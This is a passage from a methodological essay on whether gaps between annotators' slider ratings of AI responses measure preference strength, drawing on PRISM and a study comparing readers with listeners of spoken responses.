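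A project could, however, use their test of reliability for individual gaps. Each batch of 100 translations contained ten exact repeats and ten damaged copies. For the adequacy test, the researchers damaged a translation by deleting a run of words, such as four words from a sentence of nine to fifteen. At least 40 other translations separated each copy from its original, so that workers would be unlikely to remember their first score. The researchers kept a worker's ratings only if the gaps between originals and damaged copies were significantly larger than the gaps between repeats. A project that collects ratings of AI responses could check in the same way whether an annotator's gaps reflect real differences in quality. This would require some repeated ratings, but far fewer than having every pair judged twice.

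Graham and colleagues showed one translation per screen and didn't let workers return to earlier scores, so that one translation wouldn't affect the rating of another. A translation shown next to a very good one is likely to get a lower score. PRISM instead shows up to four responses together.

I expect the shared screen to work better for measuring a preference between two responses, because the annotator can set the two sliders relative to each other.

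When an annotator rates two responses on separate screens, any change in her standards between the ratings becomes part of the gap. The drawback of a shared screen is that the gap may depend on the other responses shown. If an excellent third response lowers her rating of a mediocre response more than her rating of a good one, the gap between those two widens even though neither response has changed.

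### Recording degree in a single answer

Annotators can also state directly how strongly they prefer one response, as in a graded comparison, without rating either one. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), users compared videos of two ways a robot could carry out a task and marked their preference on a single slider between the two. The centre of the slider means no preference, and the ends, at −1 and 1, mean a strong preference for one option or the other.

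Their method assumes that each user scores an option by adding up features such as speed and height, each with its own weight. The robot has to learn the weights. If r_P and r_Q are the user's scores for options P and Q, a user who makes no errors sets the slider at

(r_P − r_Q)/β

and stops at −1 or 1 if the result lies beyond the end. Here β is the lead at which that user pushes the slider all the way. For a user with a β of 5, a lead of 2 gives a position of 0.4, while leads of 5 and 9 both give 1. A more reserved user with a β of 10 would set the slider at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The robot estimates β along with the weights, so it doesn't treat 0.4 as the same strength of preference from everyone.

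A slider position between the ends lets the robot calculate the lead as a fraction of β, which rules out many more combinations of weights than a choice does. Wilde and colleagues prove that when the same questions are answered without error, the worst estimate not yet ruled out is never worse with the slider than with choices.

They then simulated 284 users of a driving system and compared the slider with a choice that included an "About Equal" option. After 20 questions, with the best method of selecting questions, the match between the learned and true weights (where 1 is perfect) was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with choices. The resulting driving improved less, from 97% of the best possible score with choices to 100% with the slider. The simulated users followed the formula that the robot assumed, which real people may not.

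Two studies with real users, one of 18 people and one of 14, gave a less clear result. Participants trained a robot to serve a drink, answering ten questions with each method. The robot predicted further answers significantly better when trained on slider answers than on choices, but the main test had it predict slider answers, which may favour slider training. Participants didn't like the slider-trained robot's behaviour significantly more, though studies this small could easily have missed a modest improvement. They found choices slightly easier than the slider and rated the two methods about equally expressive. Wilde and colleagues consider the better learning worth the small loss of ease.

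People's answers were also noisy. Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues assumed errors with a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the main simulations. With errors that large, a user whose true position is 0.2 would answer on the wrong side of the centre about a quarter of the time. They take the high figure as a sign that their model of how people answer may be inaccurate.

The designer can choose the slider's step size. The user studies used steps of 0.1. Steps of 0.5 leave five positions, which makes the slider equivalent to a five-point graded comparison. With steps of 1, the annotator can only pick one response or mark a tie. The table compares the formats for an annotator who judges four responses to one prompt.

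| | Separate ratings, 1 to 100 | Five-point graded comparison | Slider between two responses, steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers needed to cover all six pairs | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Possible sizes of a difference | 100 | 3 | 11 |
| Shows whether both responses are bad | Yes | No | No |
| Answers can contradict one another | No | Yes | Yes |

Separate ratings save work when there are many responses, but a single pair needs two ratings and only one direct comparison. The gaps between ratings are also always consistent. If A leads B by 11 points and B leads C by 3, A must lead C by 14. In direct comparisons, an annotator might call A much better than B, B much better than C, and A only slightly better than C. Such answers are awkward to train on, but the developer can see from them that the annotator may be guessing or changing her criteria. The gaps between her ratings wouldn't show this,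 because they would be consistent however she chose the ratings.

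## What a rating gap measures and what distorts it

Any two ratings produce a gap, even if the annotator set both sliders without reading the responses. To separate her preference from her habits and mistakes, it helps to assume that each rating follows a simple formula:

rating = offset + stretch × perceived quality + noise

Perceived quality is how good she finds the response, in units that equal one slider point for an annotator with average habits. Her offset is a fixed number of points added to every rating. Her stretch is how many points she moves the slider for each unit of quality, so someone with a stretch of 0.5 spreads her ratings half as widely as the average annotator would. Noise is whatever would change if she rated the same response again, such as a hasty reading or a slip of the hand. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and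 colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same formula for survey answers about happiness and health.

Subtracting her rating of response B from her rating of response A gives

r_A − r_B = stretch × (q_A − q_B) + (e_A − e_B)

where q is perceived quality and e is noise. The offset has gone, because it was in both ratings. For example, an annotator with an offset of 10 and a stretch of 0.8 who perceives the two responses at 90 and 50 would record 82 and 50 if she made no errors. With an offset of 0 she would record 72 and 40. The gap is 32 either way.

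Errors that move both ratings equally also cancel out, such as when a good mood lifts everything she rates that morning. This is the main advantage of comparing ratings from the same person. Minusa, Matsumura and colleagues (2024), in *Response Style Characterization for Repeated Measures Using the Visual Analogue Scale*, make a similar point about health research, where personal rating habits do less harm when researchers follow one patient over time than when they compare patients.

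### How noise affects the direction of a gap

Errors that affect each rating separately don't cancel in the gap. Their variances add, so noise of σ per rating becomes √2 × σ in the gap. This is why 5 points of noise per rating became about 7 in the earlier example, and 12 points would become about 17.

An annotator's true gap is the gap she would record without noise. If it is 5 points in favour of A, noise of 17 points will put B ahead about 38% of the time, compared with about 1% if the true gap is 40 points. The table adds two other cases, assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

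| True gap | Noise of 12, separate errors | Noise of 12, half the variance shared | Noise of 18, separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% wrong | 34% wrong | 42% wrong |
| 10 | 28% wrong | 20% wrong | 35% wrong |
| 20 | 12% wrong | 5% wrong | 22% wrong |
| 40 | 1% wrong | Under 0.1% wrong | 6% wrong |

In every column, the annotator is much less likely to get the direction wrong when she sees a big difference, which in theory supports reading a wide gap as a firm preference.

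Twelve points may be too low. Benjamin and colleagues estimated two kinds of error on a slider from 0 to 100. For someone with an average stretch, errors in judging the thing itself had a standard deviation of about 7 points, and errors in turning that judgment into an answer had a standard deviation of about 16. The combined standard deviation is roughly 18 points. The 16 points include variation in each person's habits from question to question, so they don't reflect carelessness alone.

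The evidence from AI responses is harder to interpret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looks for cases in PRISM where the same participant rated nearly the same thing more than once, and treats 15 points as about one standard deviation of the change in score. Since a change contains the errors of two ratings, each rating would have about 11 points of noise. But the paper also gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs of near-duplicates, which suggests much more noise. Part of that difference was probably real preference, because only 65 of the 136 pairs that differed by at least 15 points had identical responses. Repeats on separate occasions also pick up changes in mood or standards, which would cancel out if the participant rated two responses side by side.

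Some of the changes are too large to be explained by a bell curve with 12 points of noise. One participant gave the same accurate answer about burying a geocache (a hidden container in an outdoor treasure hunt) an 89 and a 15, a 74-point change that such noise should produce less than once in 50,000 repeats. Another rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The paper's explanation is that people had no real preference about such content. An untouched slider could also account for the 50.

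Occasional wild ratings, whatever their cause, make wide gaps less trustworthy than the table suggests. If an annotator sets the sliders at random for 4 in every 100 pairs, her chance of getting the direction wrong at a true gap of 40 rises from 1% to about 3%. At a true gap of 5, that chance hardly changes because she was already wrong often.

### Why wide gaps overstate the difference

A developer sees only the recorded gap, which is the true gap plus noise. Suppose an annotator's true gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 25 points, and each of her ratings has 12 points of noise. When she records a gap of 40, the true gap averages only about 27.

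This happens because true gaps near 30 are more common than true gaps near 50, so a recorded 40 is more likely to be a smaller gap that noise widened than a larger one that it narrowed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also affects small gaps, but by fewer points. A recorded 5 corresponds to a true gap of 3.4 on average.

In this example, every gap shrinks by the same proportion, about a third, so the widest recorded gaps still indicate the strongest preferences. The annotator actually prefers the lower-rated response in about 3% of pairs with a recorded gap of 40 and about 40% of pairs with a recorded gap of 5.

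When annotators differ in how noisy they are, a wider recorded gap can correspond to a narrower true gap. A careful annotator with 5 points of noise who records a gap of 30 has a true gap of about 28 on average, while a careless one with 20 points of noise who records 40 has a true gap of about 18. A developer who keeps only the widest gaps will collect disproportionately many from careless annotators. This could plausibly happen, because Benjamin and colleagues found considerable differences between people in the size of the second kind of error.

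The same caution applies to the spread of a person's ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a reanalysis of PRISM, reports that the highest and lowest ratings in a conversation were typically 52 points apart. Noise could account for part of that gap. If a participant rated four equally good responses with 12 points of noise, her highest and lowest ratings would still be about 25 points apart on average, because the gap is between the ratings with the highest and lowest errors.

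### When the same difference produces different gaps

Subtracting one rating from the other doesn't remove differences in how widely annotators spread their ratings. Two annotators could read the same pair of responses and perceive the same difference in quality, yet one might record 60 and 70 while the other records 30 and 70. They agree about which response is better and give it the same score, but their gaps are 10 and 40.

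Under the formula, both annotators could perceive the two responses at 50 and 75. The first annotator has an offset of 40 and a stretch of 0.4, so she records 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 60 and 40 + 0.4 × 75 = 70. The second has an offset of −50 and a stretch of 1.6, so the second records 30 and 70. Nobody could tell from these four ratings whether the second annotator uses more of the scale or feels four times as strongly.

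A fourfold difference is large but realistic. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that 95% of people have a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6. They measured stretch with calibration questions, which are meant to have the same answer for everyone. In some, people rated how dark a grey circle was. In others, they read a description of a situation and rated it as if it were their own. After quality checks, the researchers had answers to 18 such questions from each of 3,358 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Someone who rated the palest and darkest circles 40 and 60, when most people gave 20 and 80, would have a stretch of about a third.

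When the researchers tested people again, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in stretch persisted, compared with about half of the variation in offset. Demographic differences explained only 14% of the variation in stretch, so a developer who knew an annotator's age, income and education still couldn't correct for most of it. These results come from survey questions with the ends labelled "Lowest level possible" and "Highest level possible". The variation might be smaller among trained annotators who work from the same guidelines.

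Minusa and colleagues describe people's rating habits by the part of the line they favour. Some people keep to the low end or the high end, some go to both extremes, and some stay near the middle. Others cluster their answers on either side of the middle, typically on scales that have a neutral centre and opposite ideas at the ends. An annotator with this habit might give about 75 to everything she likes and about 25 to everything she doesn't. Her gaps would nearly all be close to 0 or 50, so a developer would learn little more from them than from a good-or-bad label for each response.

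The formula doesn't fit her because it assumes that equal steps in quality always move the slider by equal amounts. This assumption seems reasonable for most people. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), a study of how people answer wellbeing surveys, finds that most respondents use scales evenly or only mildly unevenly, and that differences in scale use have little to do with social background. Benjamin and colleagues likewise found that the relationship between one group's answers and another's is roughly linear.

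Even mildly uneven use of the scale can distort rating gaps. If an annotator moves the slider 1.2 points per unit of quality in the lower half of the scale and 0.8 in the upper half, an improvement of 10 units gives a gap of 12 between two poor responses and 8 between two good ones. She would still rank all four responses correctly, but her gaps would make the first improvement look 50% larger than the second.

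One benefit of using more of the scale is that slips in placing the slider are less likely to reverse an annotator's ranking, because the slips stay about the same size while the gaps get wider. With the two error sizes that Benjamin and colleagues estimated, the annotator whose true gap is 10 would put the wrong response ahead about 33% of the time, compared with about 8% for the annotator whose true gap is 40. They perceive the same difference, so the second annotator's preference isn't stronger, but her recorded gap is better evidence of which response she prefers.

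### Putting annotators on a common scale

The usual correction for differences in scale use is to divide each annotator's gaps by the standard deviation of that annotator's ratings. If the standard deviation is 8 for the first annotator and 32 for the second, the first's gap of 10 and the second's gap of 40 both become 1.25.

Whitfill and Slocum do this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with the amounts that annotators would pay for the better response. Their theorem shows that the division leaves each person's preferences between AI systems unchanged. But when a developer pools several people's data, the division determines how much influence each person has on the result.

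Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that they might have scaled annotators incorrectly relative to one another. They see no sign of this in their data, because the pooled values form a single peak with thin tails. The single peak is weak evidence, since pooling annotators whose ratings are stretched very differently can also produce one. The thin tails are stronger evidence, because such a mixture would tend to fatten them. But neither feature can show whether the division removed a real difference in how strongly people feel.

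Correcting each annotator's ratings separately also requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. Kirk and colleagues made this possible in PRISM by linking every rating to an anonymous participant ID. Many preference datasets have no such link.

#### Too few ratings

A standard deviation calculated from a handful of ratings is unreliable. An annotator whose ratings have a long-run standard deviation of 20 could easily show 15 or 25 in her first ten. A gap of 30 between two of her ratings would then equal 2.0 or 1.2 standard deviations, depending on which ten responses she saw. This was a minor problem for Whitfill and Slocum, who had more than 25,000 judgments from five annotators. PRISM has about 49 ratings per participant, which leaves an error of around 10% in each person's standard deviation even if those ratings are representative of how that person rates.

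In PRISM, ratings after the opening turn were closer together, so the standard deviation of a participant's ratings depends partly on how long their conversations were. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a study that builds on the dataset, conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so about half of all ratings come from later turns. If two participants used the slider in exactly the same way, the one who had longer conversations would have a smaller standard deviation, and dividing by it would inflate that participant's rating gaps.

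Annotators who barely vary their ratings cause the worst distortions, and Broukhim and colleagues found some in one of their groups. If someone's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, dividing by it turns a careless difference of 3 points into 1.5, which is more than the second annotator's deliberate gap of 40 became.

Estimating the stretch from calibration questions doesn't solve this problem. Even with 18 questions per person, Benjamin and colleagues' estimates had an average standard error of 0.27. For someone with a true stretch of 0.4, an estimate could easily be 0.13 or 0.67. Dividing her gap of 10 by these gives 77 or 15, when the right answer is 25. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that correcting each person's answers would produce outliers and serious bias, so they estimate averages and correlations for whole groups, using methods that never divide by one person's stretch. Group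 estimates are enough for a survey of happiness, but training on rating gaps needs a value for each pair.

#### Erasing real differences

Dividing by the standard deviation treats every difference in spread as a difference in how annotators use the scale. Benjamin and colleagues object that this confuses scale use with real differences in what people are rating. Suppose the annotator with a standard deviation of 8 had judged poems of similar quality, while the one with 32 had judged answers about medicine doses, some of them dangerous. The correction would give a slightly better poem and a much safer dose the same value of 1.25, removing the distinction that the nursing company and the writing company needed from the ratings.

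Dividing by each annotator's standard deviation also hides real differences when two people judge the same responses but one has stronger preferences. An annotator who finds most chatbot answers about equally useful should have narrow gaps, and the division would make her preferences look as strong as everyone else's.

Calibration questions can avoid this because everyone rates the same things. For AI responses, a project could give all its annotators the same few pairs. But people can disagree about how much a missing oven temperature matters, so differences in their gaps would still reflect both habit and preference. Grey circles leave much less room for taste, but they capture only the habits that people carry from one kind of question to another. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that these general habits account for roughly three-fifths of the total variation in scale use, with the rest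 specific to what people are rating.

A developer can also leave the gaps uncorrected and compare each one only with others from the same annotator, as Kaufmann and colleagues do with signals such as response times. This removes the stretch without estimating it, but the developer can't tell whether one annotator feels more strongly than another.

### The top of the scale

Sliders end at 100, which compresses the gaps between good responses. If an annotator gives a very good response 95 and then reads one that deserves 20 points more, she can add only 5. If two responses both deserve more than 100, she has to rate them as a tie.

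Participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study rated spoken responses about 75 on average and written ones about 69. A response rated 75 can score at most 25 points below a better one but up to 74 points above a worse one, so the widest gaps always involve a bad response. A developer who gives these gaps the most weight will mainly teach the reward model to avoid bad answers, and will teach it less about what separates a good answer from an excellent one. The developer may want that emphasis, but it results from the limits of the rating scale rather than from anything the annotators said.

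Annotators with a wide stretch reach the end of the scale sooner. If the two annotators from the earlier example perceive a pair of responses at 94 and 99, the one with a stretch of 0.4 records about 78 and 80, while the one with a stretch of 1.6 reaches the limit and records 100 for both. She usually leaves the wider gaps, but here her gap is zero, and no later rescaling can recover her preference.

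The peak at 100 in PRISM's scores suggests that this happens often with AI responses, although some participants may have pushed the slider to the end without much thought. Designers can make the labels more extreme so that people save the last few points for rare cases. Benjamin and colleagues chose their labels partly for this reason, and few of the answers they collected were at either end. But PRISM's scores peaked at 100 even though the label "Perfect" already sounds extreme.

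### Order and length

Anything that raises one rating more than the other changes the gap. Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated responses higher when they came second and when they were longer. If coming second adds 4 points to an annotator's rating, and her true gap is 3 points in favour of the first response, she will on average record a gap of 1 point in favour of the second. If her true gap were 40 points, she would on average record 36, still in favour of the first.

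Showing the responses in random order makes the effect of order cancel out across a large dataset, but it doesn't correct individual gaps. With one-off collection, each pair is rated only once, in one order. If the project recorded the order, it could subtract the average effect from each gap afterwards, which isn't possible with a bare choice. But order affects some annotators more than others, so this would correct too much for some and too little for others.

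Length is harder to correct for because it can be a reason for the preference. A recipe that includes the oven temperature is longer than one without it, and a cook should prefer it. Subtracting a fixed amount from a rating for every extra hundred words would remove part of that preference along with any credit annotators give to padding.

### Predictions

Researchers can test the formula's predictions by asking annotators for more than one kind of answer. If an annotator rates two responses and then calls them a tie, her true gap should be close to zero, and across many such ties A should be rated higher as often as B. With 12 points of separate noise in each rating, the recorded gaps would still average about 14 points, ignoring direction. A much smaller average would suggest that the two ratings share most of their errors, or that annotators set the second slider by looking at the first.

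Gaps should be wider when the annotator declares a winner, and the winner should usually have the higher rating. Exceptions should be most common when the gap is small, but they should also occur when both ratings are close to 100, because the annotator may clearly prefer one response but have little room to rate it higher.

When an annotator rates the same pair twice, a wider first gap should also make her more likely to favor the same response again. Suppose the annotator whose true gaps have a standard deviation of 25 rates her old pairs again after she has forgotten them. A response that first led by 5 points should lead again only about 56% of the time. One that first led by 40 should lead again about 89% of the time, though its average lead should shrink to 27 points. If gaps of 40 reversed as often as gaps of 5, we could not use the size of a gap to judge how firm her preference is.

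Repeated ratings from several annotators could also show where the noise comes from. If most of it comes from placing the slider, the annotator who recorded 60 and 70 should reverse her preference more often than the one who recorded 30 and 70. If most of it comes from judging the responses, the two should reverse about equally often, and the first annotator's gap of 10 would reflect as firm a preference as the second's gap of 40.

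## A direct test with ratings and declared choices in text and audio

Broukhim and colleagues collected data that can show whether rating gaps are small when annotators declare a tie and large when they declare a winner. The data come from people who read the responses and people who heard them read aloud.

### Two sliders, then a choice

The researchers drew 100 pairs of responses from the PRISM conversations in which participants could talk about anything, leaving out offensive or distressing content. They took 25 of the pairs from those with the largest differences in length, at least 449 characters. A speech program called Kokoro read all 200 responses aloud in the same neutral voice.

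The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned half to read and half to listen. Everyone saw the earlier conversation in writing, then read or heard the two responses one after the other. Participants rated each response on PRISM's slider and then chose A, B or a tie. Each person judged 20 pairs, plus a test pair in which one response was nonsense. They excluded the 12 people who preferred the nonsense. That left 48 readers and 46 listeners, so each response received about nine ratings in each format.

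The form told participants to adjust every slider before submitting, which should have prevented most of the false 50s found in PRISM.

### Gaps on ties and on declared winners

| | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap when they declared a tie | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Average gap when they declared a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
| Median gap when they declared a winner | 34 | 20 |

These gaps measure only the size of the difference between two ratings, regardless of which response was rated higher. If participants had set the sliders at random, the average gap would have been about the same whether they declared a tie or chose a winner. Instead, it was about thirteen times as wide for winners as for ties among readers, and seven times as wide among listeners. This is good evidence that an individual's gap is informative about whether that person has a preference at all. The evidence comes from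 gaps within single trials, before any averaging of a response's ratings across people.

The average gap on ties, 3.3 points, is almost suspiciously small. Separate noise of 12 points in each rating would have produced an average gap of about 14 points, as predicted earlier. A gap of 3.3 would require only about 3 points of noise. Participants who thought the responses were equally good probably just set the second slider level with the first.

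Lining up the sliders is a way of comparing the responses directly, so it isn't necessarily a fault. But it means the small gaps on ties can't show how accurately people rate single responses.

### Why the match is weaker than it looks

Participants made their choice straight after rating the responses. A participant who had just put one slider far to the right of the other would have looked inconsistent if she had then declared a tie. She could also choose from the slider positions without thinking about the responses again. Hiding the numbers wouldn't prevent this, since she could still see which slider was further along.

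The choice could also influence the ratings, if a participant decides while reading that she prefers A and then sets the sliders to match. In either case, she has made one judgment and recorded it twice. The agreement shows that people use the two formats consistently, but not that they would make the same judgment if they compared the pair again. A stronger test would collect the choice on another day, after the participant had forgotten where she set the sliders.

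The choice also had only three options, so a participant with a gap of 15 and one with a gap of 70 would both have clicked "A". The results therefore distinguish a preference from no preference, but they don't show that the participant with the wider gap was more decisive. Testing that would require a graded comparison or a repeat of the same choice.

A developer who already has the declared choices learns nothing new from small rating gaps on ties. The gaps would be worth collecting if they showed how firmly annotators prefer one response when they do declare a winner, but the test has no second measure of firmness to compare them with in those cases.

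### What the "decision threshold" measures

Broukhim and colleagues call the average rating gap when annotators declare a winner a "decision threshold" and conclude that listeners have a narrower one than readers. But an average can't show the smallest gap at which people declare a winner, which is what the name suggests. For example, two annotators might both declare a winner whenever their ratings differ by at least 5 points. If one rates her pairs 10, 20 and 30 points apart and the other rates his 40, 50 and 60 points apart, their averages are 20 and 50, even though their thresholds are the same.

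On the 30 prompts for which the paper gives tie rates, listeners declared a tie 34% of the time and readers 36%. If people needed less of a reason to pick a spoken response, listeners should have declared fewer ties than readers, and the small difference gives little support to that idea. It fits better with listeners placing the two responses closer together on the slider.

Differences in how widely people spread their ratings explain only some of this. On another set of 30 prompts, the researchers corrected for these differences by dividing each gap between two responses to the same prompt by the standard deviation of that person's ratings. Listeners' gaps were 29% narrower than readers' before the correction and 21% narrower after it.

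Memory may play a part. In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz compares hearing a waiter recite the specials with reading a menu. The listening diner may struggle to recall the first dish by the end, while the reading diner can look back. Listeners in the experiment could replay the first response after hearing the second, but did so in only 23% of trials. An annotator who only vaguely remembers the first response might hesitate to rate the second much higher or lower. Listeners also gave higher ratings on average, which left them less room at the top of the scale.

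### What moved the gap when the words stayed the same

Each response had the same wording in both formats, so the narrower gaps among listeners must come from how people received or rated the words. Two follow-up experiments with new participants varied the delivery further. In the first, 48 people heard 30 of the pairs in one of three other voices. In the second, 45 people heard the earlier conversation as well as the responses, with either one voice for both speakers or a separate voice for each. The table gives the average and median gap when participants declared a winner. The two sets of prompts share 15 pairs.

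| Prompts | Delivery | Average gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 | Written | 41.4 | 35 |
| First 30 | Original voice | 29.3 | 21 |
| First 30 | Male voice from Kokoro | 28.1 | 22 |
| First 30 | Voice from the program Qwen3-TTS | 26.1 | 16 |
| First 30 | Voice from the program Chatterbox | 36.7 | 27 |
| Second 30 | Written | 31.9 | 24.5 |
| Second 30 | Original voice, written history | 19.0 | 14 |
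| Second 30 | Original voice, history in one voice | 16.5 | 11 |
| Second 30 | Original voice, history in two voices | 29.1 | 25 |

Chatterbox was the most expressive voice, with pitch that varied 1.9 times as much as the original voice's. After adjusting for differences between participants and prompts, the researchers estimate that it closed about 61% of the distance between listeners and readers. The evidence for this is thin. The 6.9-point difference from the original voice was not statistically significant, and even when the researchers corrected for each person's spread of ratings, it was not significant after they allowed for the number of comparisons. Chatterbox also spoke faster, at 200 words a minute compared with 158. Broukhim and colleagues therefore treat expressiveness as a leading candidate that has not been established as the cause.

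Using two voices for the conversation widened the rating gaps by about 68% of the difference between the original audio condition and text. With one voice for both speakers, the gaps stayed as narrow as in the original audio condition. The difference between one and two voices was 12.9 points, which was statistically significant before, but not after, correcting for the spread of each person's ratings.

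Rating gaps also depended on the prompts. The average gap among readers was 41.4 on one set of prompts and 31.9 on the other, and among the original listeners it fell from 29.3 to 19.0, although each group received the responses in the same format for both sets. This difference of about 10 points is nearly as large as the difference between reading and listening. It may be legitimate, because some sets of prompts produce pairs of responses that are further apart in quality.

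#### People who barely moved the sliders

In the one-voice condition, 10 of the 22 participants gave ratings with a standard deviation below 10 points, compared with 2 of 23 in the two-voice condition and about one in seven of the original readers and listeners on the same prompts. Participants who give every response a similar score produce small gaps whatever they think of the responses, so they alone could have made the one-voice condition's average gap small.

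To check this, the researchers split the group by how long people took. The faster half gave ratings that didn't distinguish between responses, while the slower half had an average gap of 19.6, close to the original listeners' 19.0. The researchers conclude that the narrow gaps don't depend on the people who barely moved the sliders. They made this split after seeing the problem, and they can't tell whether the single voice bored people or the sample was unlucky.

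The choices from this condition fit less well with the idea that small gaps mean weak preferences. Participants called a tie only 29% of the time, less often than the readers or the original listeners, yet when they did declare a winner, the gap was 11 points or less half the time. Some may have picked a winner without much thought. Others may have had a clear preference but seen no reason to drag the sliders far apart when the next question let them state it directly. A developer who had only the slider ratings would have recorded a weak preference in both cases.

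#### Order and length

Participants rated the response they read or heard second about 2.6 points higher than the first, with no significant difference between text and audio. This increase is almost as large as the average rating gap when participants declared a tie.

For the same difference in length, the longer response's rating rose by 4.9 points among readers and 3.5 among listeners, though the evidence for a difference between the two groups was borderline (p = 0.045). Readers can see at a glance that one response is longer, while listeners have to hear all of it. A stronger effect of length would widen readers' rating gaps when the longer response is also the preferred one. The sample probably exaggerates this effect, because the researchers chose a quarter of the pairs for their large differences in length.

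Listeners gave higher ratings to responses whose sound quality they also rated higher. A sound-quality rating one standard deviation higher went with a response rating 7.8 points higher, even though the form asked about the two separately. Listeners may have marked down good answers that sounded poor, or rated the sound more generously when they liked the answer. The order and length effects were largely unchanged after taking sound quality into account.

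### How well one person's ratings match another's

To measure agreement between participants, Broukhim and colleagues used the intraclass correlation. It is the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves:

ICC = V_response/(V_response + V_rater + V_residual)

V_response is how much the responses differ in their average ratings. V_rater is how much people differ in their offsets, meaning how high or low they generally rate. V_residual is the remaining variation, including careless ratings and differences in taste. The statistic is 1 if people all agree on the rating for each response, and 0 if the responses have no differences that people agree on.

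Among readers on the second set of 30 prompts, the three variances were 59, 171 and 470, so the intraclass correlation was 59/700, or 0.085. Across all 100 prompts it was higher, at 0.241 for one reader and 0.312 for one listener. A model that adjusts for order and trial position gave estimates of 0.295 and 0.333, with no significant difference between reading and listening. All of these values count as poor on the scale the researchers use.

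Averaging helps because personal habits and errors partly cancel out. With k raters, the reliability of the average is

k × ICC/(1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

A single reader's ratings have a reliability of 0.241. Averaging the ratings of three readers raises this to 0.49, and averaging four raises it to 0.56, past the usual threshold of 0.5 for moderate reliability. The full panels of about nine reached 0.738 for written responses, just below the usual threshold of 0.75 for good reliability, and 0.806 for spoken ones, above it. The earlier figure of roughly nine raters is based on these results.

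The 0.241 statistic measures how well people agree with one another, not how reliable one annotator's rating gap is. A reader who always prefers short answers, and would give the same ratings every time, still lowers it if the other readers prefer long ones. Nobody in the experiment judged the same pair twice, so the results can't separate a steady personal taste from a careless rating. Differences in people's general rating level also lower the statistic, and agreement that one prompt got better responses than another raises it, although both cancel when one rating is subtracted from the other.

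Both are a problem for a developer who wants to know what most people prefer. The leftover variance of 470 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 points per rating. If these departures are unrelated for the two responses, one reader's gap would typically differ from the average gap of a very large panel by about 31 points. Averaging the ratings of nine readers would reduce that difference to about 10 points.

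### Text winners and audio winners

The researchers also compared the panel of readers with the panel of listeners. For each prompt, they averaged each panel's roughly nine ratings of each response and counted the response with the higher average as that panel's winner. The two panels had the same winner for 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as chance would produce.

Agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs in which both panels had a rating gap above a cut-off. It kept rising as they raised the cut-off, though fewer pairs qualified each time. They conclude that text and audio converge only when preferences are strong.

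These are panel gaps, so they don't show whether one listener with a gap of 30 would be more likely to share a reader's choice than one with a gap of 5. A pair can pass the cut-off because all nine people lean slightly towards A or because a few of them strongly prefer it. Random error alone would also produce the rise in agreement, because small panel gaps are the most likely to favour the wrong response.

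The 53% agreement between readers and listeners also doesn't show that listening changed people's preferences. On 30 of the prompts, the researchers split each panel at random. The two halves of the readers' panel picked the same winner only 54% of the time on average, and the two halves of the listeners' panel 56%. Full panels are less noisy than half-panels, but these figures imply that two full panels would still agree only about 59% of the time if the format made no difference. With 100 prompts, 53% is not clearly lower than that.

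A separate analysis gives better evidence that format matters. Across all prompts together, listening didn't shift preferences towards either response. But the shift varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, more than chance could easily explain. Format seems to have shifted preferences considerably for some pairs, in different directions.

In the most extreme case, the user asked for an interesting fact about fishes. Response A gave three facts and response B gave one. Readers rated A at 82 and B at 48 on average, while listeners rated A at 58 and B at 91. One reader praised A for giving "interesting facts", while a listener complained that three facts were more than the user had asked for. In another pair, one response recommended something to watch and then continued with an invented dialogue. Readers rated it 68 and the alternative 66, while listeners, who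 couldn't skip the extra text, rated it 34 and the alternative 75.

These are the largest differences among 100 prompts, so chance has probably exaggerated them. They still show how a change in format can alter how strongly people prefer a response, as well as how they use the slider. For example, an irrelevant paragraph delays a reader for a moment but a listener for perhaps half a minute.

### Gaps between AI ratings

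The researchers also had language models rate the same responses, ten times each. In both text and audio, people agreed more on prompts where a model's average ratings were further apart. For every extra 10 points between GPT-4o's average ratings, the intraclass correlation among listeners for that prompt was about 0.14 higher. Ratings from two other models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash, showed the same pattern with smaller slopes.

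The numerator of the intraclass correlation is the variation between responses, so the correlation rises almost automatically when people rate two responses further apart. The finding is therefore essentially that models and people tend to rate the same pairs far apart. This is useful for planning, but it reveals little about whether one person's wide gap reflects a firm preference.

Broukhim and colleagues propose using the models to decide how many people should judge each pair. In the fifth of pairs with the widest AI gap, one person's ratings matched the panel's winner 76% of the time for audio and 78% for text. In the fifth with the narrowest gap, the figures were 52% and 49%. They suggest using two raters instead of three when the AI gap exceeds 9 points for audio or 23 for text. This saves a third of the cost on those pairs, but they make up only a fifth of the total, so the overall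 saving is about 7%.

Over all pairs, one person matched the panel 60% of the time for audio and 61% for text. These figures are inflated because the panel's average includes that person's own ratings. If nine people rated at random, each would still match the winner of the nine-person average about 61% of the time, so the 50% baseline the paper uses is too low. The results don't prove that individuals fail to predict the panel, though, because people who gave both responses the same rating would lower the observed figures.

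### Choosing a cut-off or keeping the gap

Broukhim and colleagues advise developers who turn ratings into labels to set separate cut-offs for text and audio, or to keep the continuous gaps. They warn that a cut-off chosen for text could turn spoken preferences into ties. The medians support this, since a cut-off of 20 points would turn about half of the winners that listeners declared into ties, and a smaller share of those that readers declared. They also warn that such a cut-off could reverse preferences, but this seems wrong for a cut-off on the gap itself, which can turn a gap in favour of A into a tie but never into a win for B.

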